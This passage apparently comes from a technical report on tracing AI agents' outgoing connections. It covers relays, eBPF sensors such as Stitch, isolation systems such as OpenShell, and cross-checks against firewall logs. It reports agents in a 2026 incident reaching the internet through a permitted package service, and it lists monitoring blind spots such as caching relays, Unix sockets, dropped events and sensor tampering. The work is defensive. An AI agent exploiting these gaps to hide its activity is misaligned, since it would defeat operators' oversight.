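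Several common programs act as relays in this way. An agent may control a browser that is already running, and the browser then contacts the website, possibly over a connection that the user's own tab opened. A harness may use the Docker daemon to upload a container image, in which case the daemon sends the data, or to start a container, whose processes descend from the container runtime instead of the harness. The local DNS resolver described earlier is also a relay. The scheduled job is similar, except that the link is a file instead of a local connection.

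Some relays are there for security. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenShell, Nvidia's system for isolating agents. A process called the broker intercepts each of the agent's socket calls and passes it to a supervisor, which checks the policy, adds any credentials and opens the real connection. All outside connections therefore belong to the supervisor. OpenShell starts a separate supervisor for each agent, so a sensor can still identify the agent, but needs the broker's or supervisor's records to identify process 4112.

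A relay on another machine is harder to follow, because the agent's machine records only a connection to a permitted internal address. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents in the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face reached the internet mainly through an internal service meant to give them controlled access to software packages. Ghosh acknowledges a related limit in Tracekit Box, which controls which hosts an agent may contact but not what those hosts do with the data. A permitted service that fetches content for its callers, such as the proxy for Go packages, can pass data on.

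### Pairing incoming and outgoing connections

A sensor on the relay's machine can try to match each outgoing connection with the request that caused it. Powelson, Kuzniar and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Pivot Attack Detection via System and Network Information*, do this with an eBPF system called Stitch. They designed it to detect pivoting, in which an attacker reaches a protected machine by sending traffic through another machine that has access to it. Stitch works in four steps:

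1. When a packet arrives, Stitch records the connection's addresses, ports, start time and total size, and labels the receiving socket with the connection's identifier.
2. When a process accepts the connection, the process receives the label. Its child processes inherit it.
3. When a labeled process opens an outgoing connection, Stitch copies the label to the new socket.
4. For each outgoing packet, Stitch uses the label to look up the incoming connection and compares the two.

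Stitch treats the pair as possible pivoting if

|t_in − t_out| ≤ 1 s and |s_in − s_out| ≤ 6,500 bytes,

where t is a connection's start time and s its size so far. The size limit allows for the extra data that a relay tool exchanges while setting up the incoming connection. Stitch then checks how often the machine has contacted the destination. With the standard setting, it raises no alert for destinations with more than 10 connections, on the assumption that administrators already know about them.

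Powelson and colleagues tested Stitch on a web server with four common relay and scanning tools. With the settings they used, it detected all the attacks. A simpler detector that used only size and timing found at most 76% of them, and it wrongly flagged 42% of harmless traffic on average, compared with 0.18% for Stitch. Stitch's destination check accounts for part of the difference. Raising the check's limit from 10 to 100 connections increased Stitch's false-positive rate from 0.23% to 3.26%. That is still far below 42%, so tracing the process seems to be the more important improvement.

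Powelson and colleagues also ran Stitch for 52 days on a university server with about 4,000 users and made 85 test attacks through the server. The attacks all used the same two endpoints, so Stitch began treating the destination as familiar after ten alerts. They argue that the ten alerts identified all the machines involved. That is enough to start an investigation, but a complete record of egress would need all 85 pairs. A sensor could provide them by storing the pairs from step 3 and applying the other checks only to alerts.

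The false-positive rate on this server was 0.005%, but Stitch still raised about nine false alerts a day for more than three weeks because several users were forwarding connections to an internal database. Stitch correctly detected the relaying but had no information about whether it was authorized. In a second deployment, on a public web server and its database server, Stitch raised 38 false alerts in 32 days. The researchers ran no attacks there, so the detection rate for that deployment is unknown.

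Stitch added less than 0.1 percentage points to processor use in the testbed, which makes this kind of pairing cheap enough for a relay. It works best if the relay forwards data at once and almost unchanged, as Powelson and colleagues assume. Many ordinary relays don't:

- A package service may answer from its cache or fetch a file in advance.
- A proxy may keep a connection to a server open for hours and use it for many requests, so the outgoing connection starts long before the incoming one.
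- A relay that compresses data or combines several requests changes the sizes.

Process labels can also be ambiguous. The paper describes a table that stores one incoming connection per process, so if a process serves three agents at once, its label may refer to the latest request instead of the one that caused an outgoing connection. Local programs often reach the Docker daemon through a Unix socket, which carries data between processes without network packets. Stitch starts from packets, so it misses these requests, and a sensor would need to hook the socket to catch them.

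### Trust in the kernel and the sensor

An operator can rely on the sensor's records only if the agent cannot control the sensor. Controlling eBPF programs requires administrator rights, which most agent tasks don't need. If the operator gives the agent those rights on the host, or runs it in a container that has them, the agent can control the sensor. Running the agent under an unprivileged account, with the sensor and its stored records outside the agent's container, prevents this as long as the kernel is secure.

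A program that gains control of the kernel has at least the same privileges as the sensor, so the operator can't trust records made after that point. eBPF itself must also be secure. Powelson and colleagues note that some kernel versions had eBPF vulnerabilities, although developers have fixed the ones they list.

Some descriptions of kernel monitoring leave out these conditions. Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries "tamper-proof". In its product announcement in Help Net Security, Sysdig promises a kernel record that "a compromised or rogue agent cannot tamper with", but does not explain which privileges the agent may have or where the record is stored.

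Research papers with similar designs are more cautious. Cui and colleagues write that eBPF's safety mechanisms "do not establish an absolute security boundary", and Agent-Warden assumes that a compromised agent has not gained kernel-level privileges. King and colleagues assume a working sensor and treat whether an agent can escape its container as out of scope. Their log would show some attempts to interfere with the tracer, but none of their numerical features include those attempts. Sysdig's claim is plausible for an unprivileged agent on a sound kernel, if the product sends its records to another machine quickly. The announcement gives no evidence that the claim holds under other conditions.

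A trustworthy sensor can also lose events when the machine is busy. If a buffer holds B events, the kernel produces r events per second and the user-space process reads c per second, then an empty buffer fills in

T = B / (r − c)

seconds when r is greater than c. Suppose a 64 MiB buffer holds events of 512 bytes each, which gives B = 131,072. If a large build produces 200,000 events per second and the sensor reads 150,000, the buffer is full after 2.6 seconds. The sensor then loses a quarter of all new events until the build slows down.

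The losses occur mostly in the busiest moments, which for an agent are often builds and package installations. Filtering inside the kernel, as AgentSight does, reduces the risk. Powelson and colleagues found a similar limit in Stitch, which missed attacks under heavy load when its connection table held only 256 entries. A table of 10,240 entries needed only 240 kB and kept detection at up to 100% with 20,480 new connections per second.

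Counting lost events doesn't recover their records. A system that must approve each action can avoid a gap in the records by stopping. If Tracekit Box cannot store a required record, it stops the microVM and counts the record as missing. An eBPF sensor that only observes lets the work continue, which is usually better for the agent's user but leaves the evidence incomplete.

### Records from relays, networks and providers

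An operator can add another record where the kernel's record ends. If it ends at a relay, the relay's own log is the natural choice. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes an open-source proxy for coding agents that runs outside the agent's process. Each entry in the proxy's log includes a hash linked to the previous entry, so an operator can detect later changes to old entries. Like any proxy, it covers only the traffic that passes through it.

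The log must also be out of the agent's reach, so Abdollahi and colleagues put OpenShell's supervisor in a separate virtual machine, with hardware protection between it, the agent's virtual machine and the host. The agent's machine can reach the network and stored files only through the supervisor's machine, which checks and logs each request. These controls are meant to hold even if the agent takes over its own kernel. If someone later compromises the supervisor's machine, an external append-only ledger makes changes to earlier records detectable.

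This protection reduces network throughput by 51 to 70% compared with running the agent and supervisor in one virtual machine. The measurements come from a development board that approximates the intended Arm hardware, so the reduction on a real server may differ. Abdollahi and colleagues also note that the log does not trace the agent's computations or show the intent behind a permitted action.

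The operator has to match the relay's log with the sensor's records to identify the process that made a request. For a local proxy, the client's address and port can be enough. If the proxy, process 900, logs a request from 172.17.0.5, port 50514, the sensor's record for that port and time identifies the client as process 4112. Across several services, it works better for the harness to add an identifier to each request, which each service logs and copies into the requests it sends on.

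Such identifiers depend on every service along the route passing them on. Powelson and colleagues raise this objection to systems that label network traffic, since a device that does not take part can drop the label. An application can also attach the wrong identifier by mistake. The sensor's record of the first connection provides a check on the identifier, because the kernel assigns the port independently of it.

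For traffic that leaves the machine, a firewall or router on separate hardware can provide an independent record. It does not depend on the machine's kernel, and it covers microVMs and containers under gVisor. The operator can compare its byte count with the sensor's:

U = N − Σ bᵢ,

where N is the number of bytes that the firewall recorded, bᵢ is the sensor's count for connection i, and U is the unexplained remainder. If the firewall recorded 5,000,000 bytes and the sensor accounts for 4,998,206, the remaining 1,794 bytes could be an upload the size of process 4112's. In practice, the two devices may count headers or retransmissions differently, and such a small remainder would be lost among these errors. Matching individual connections by address, port and time is more reliable, because even a tiny upload appears as a connection without a sensor record.

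A firewall record can't cover a search that runs on the model provider's server. To track these searches, the operator needs the provider's logs, with enough detail to identify the request, the tool and the destination. The operator should find out before deployment whether the provider keeps such logs, for how long, and who may read them. If the provider offers none, the operator can turn off the provider's search tool and run one on the monitored machine, where the sensor can record its connections.
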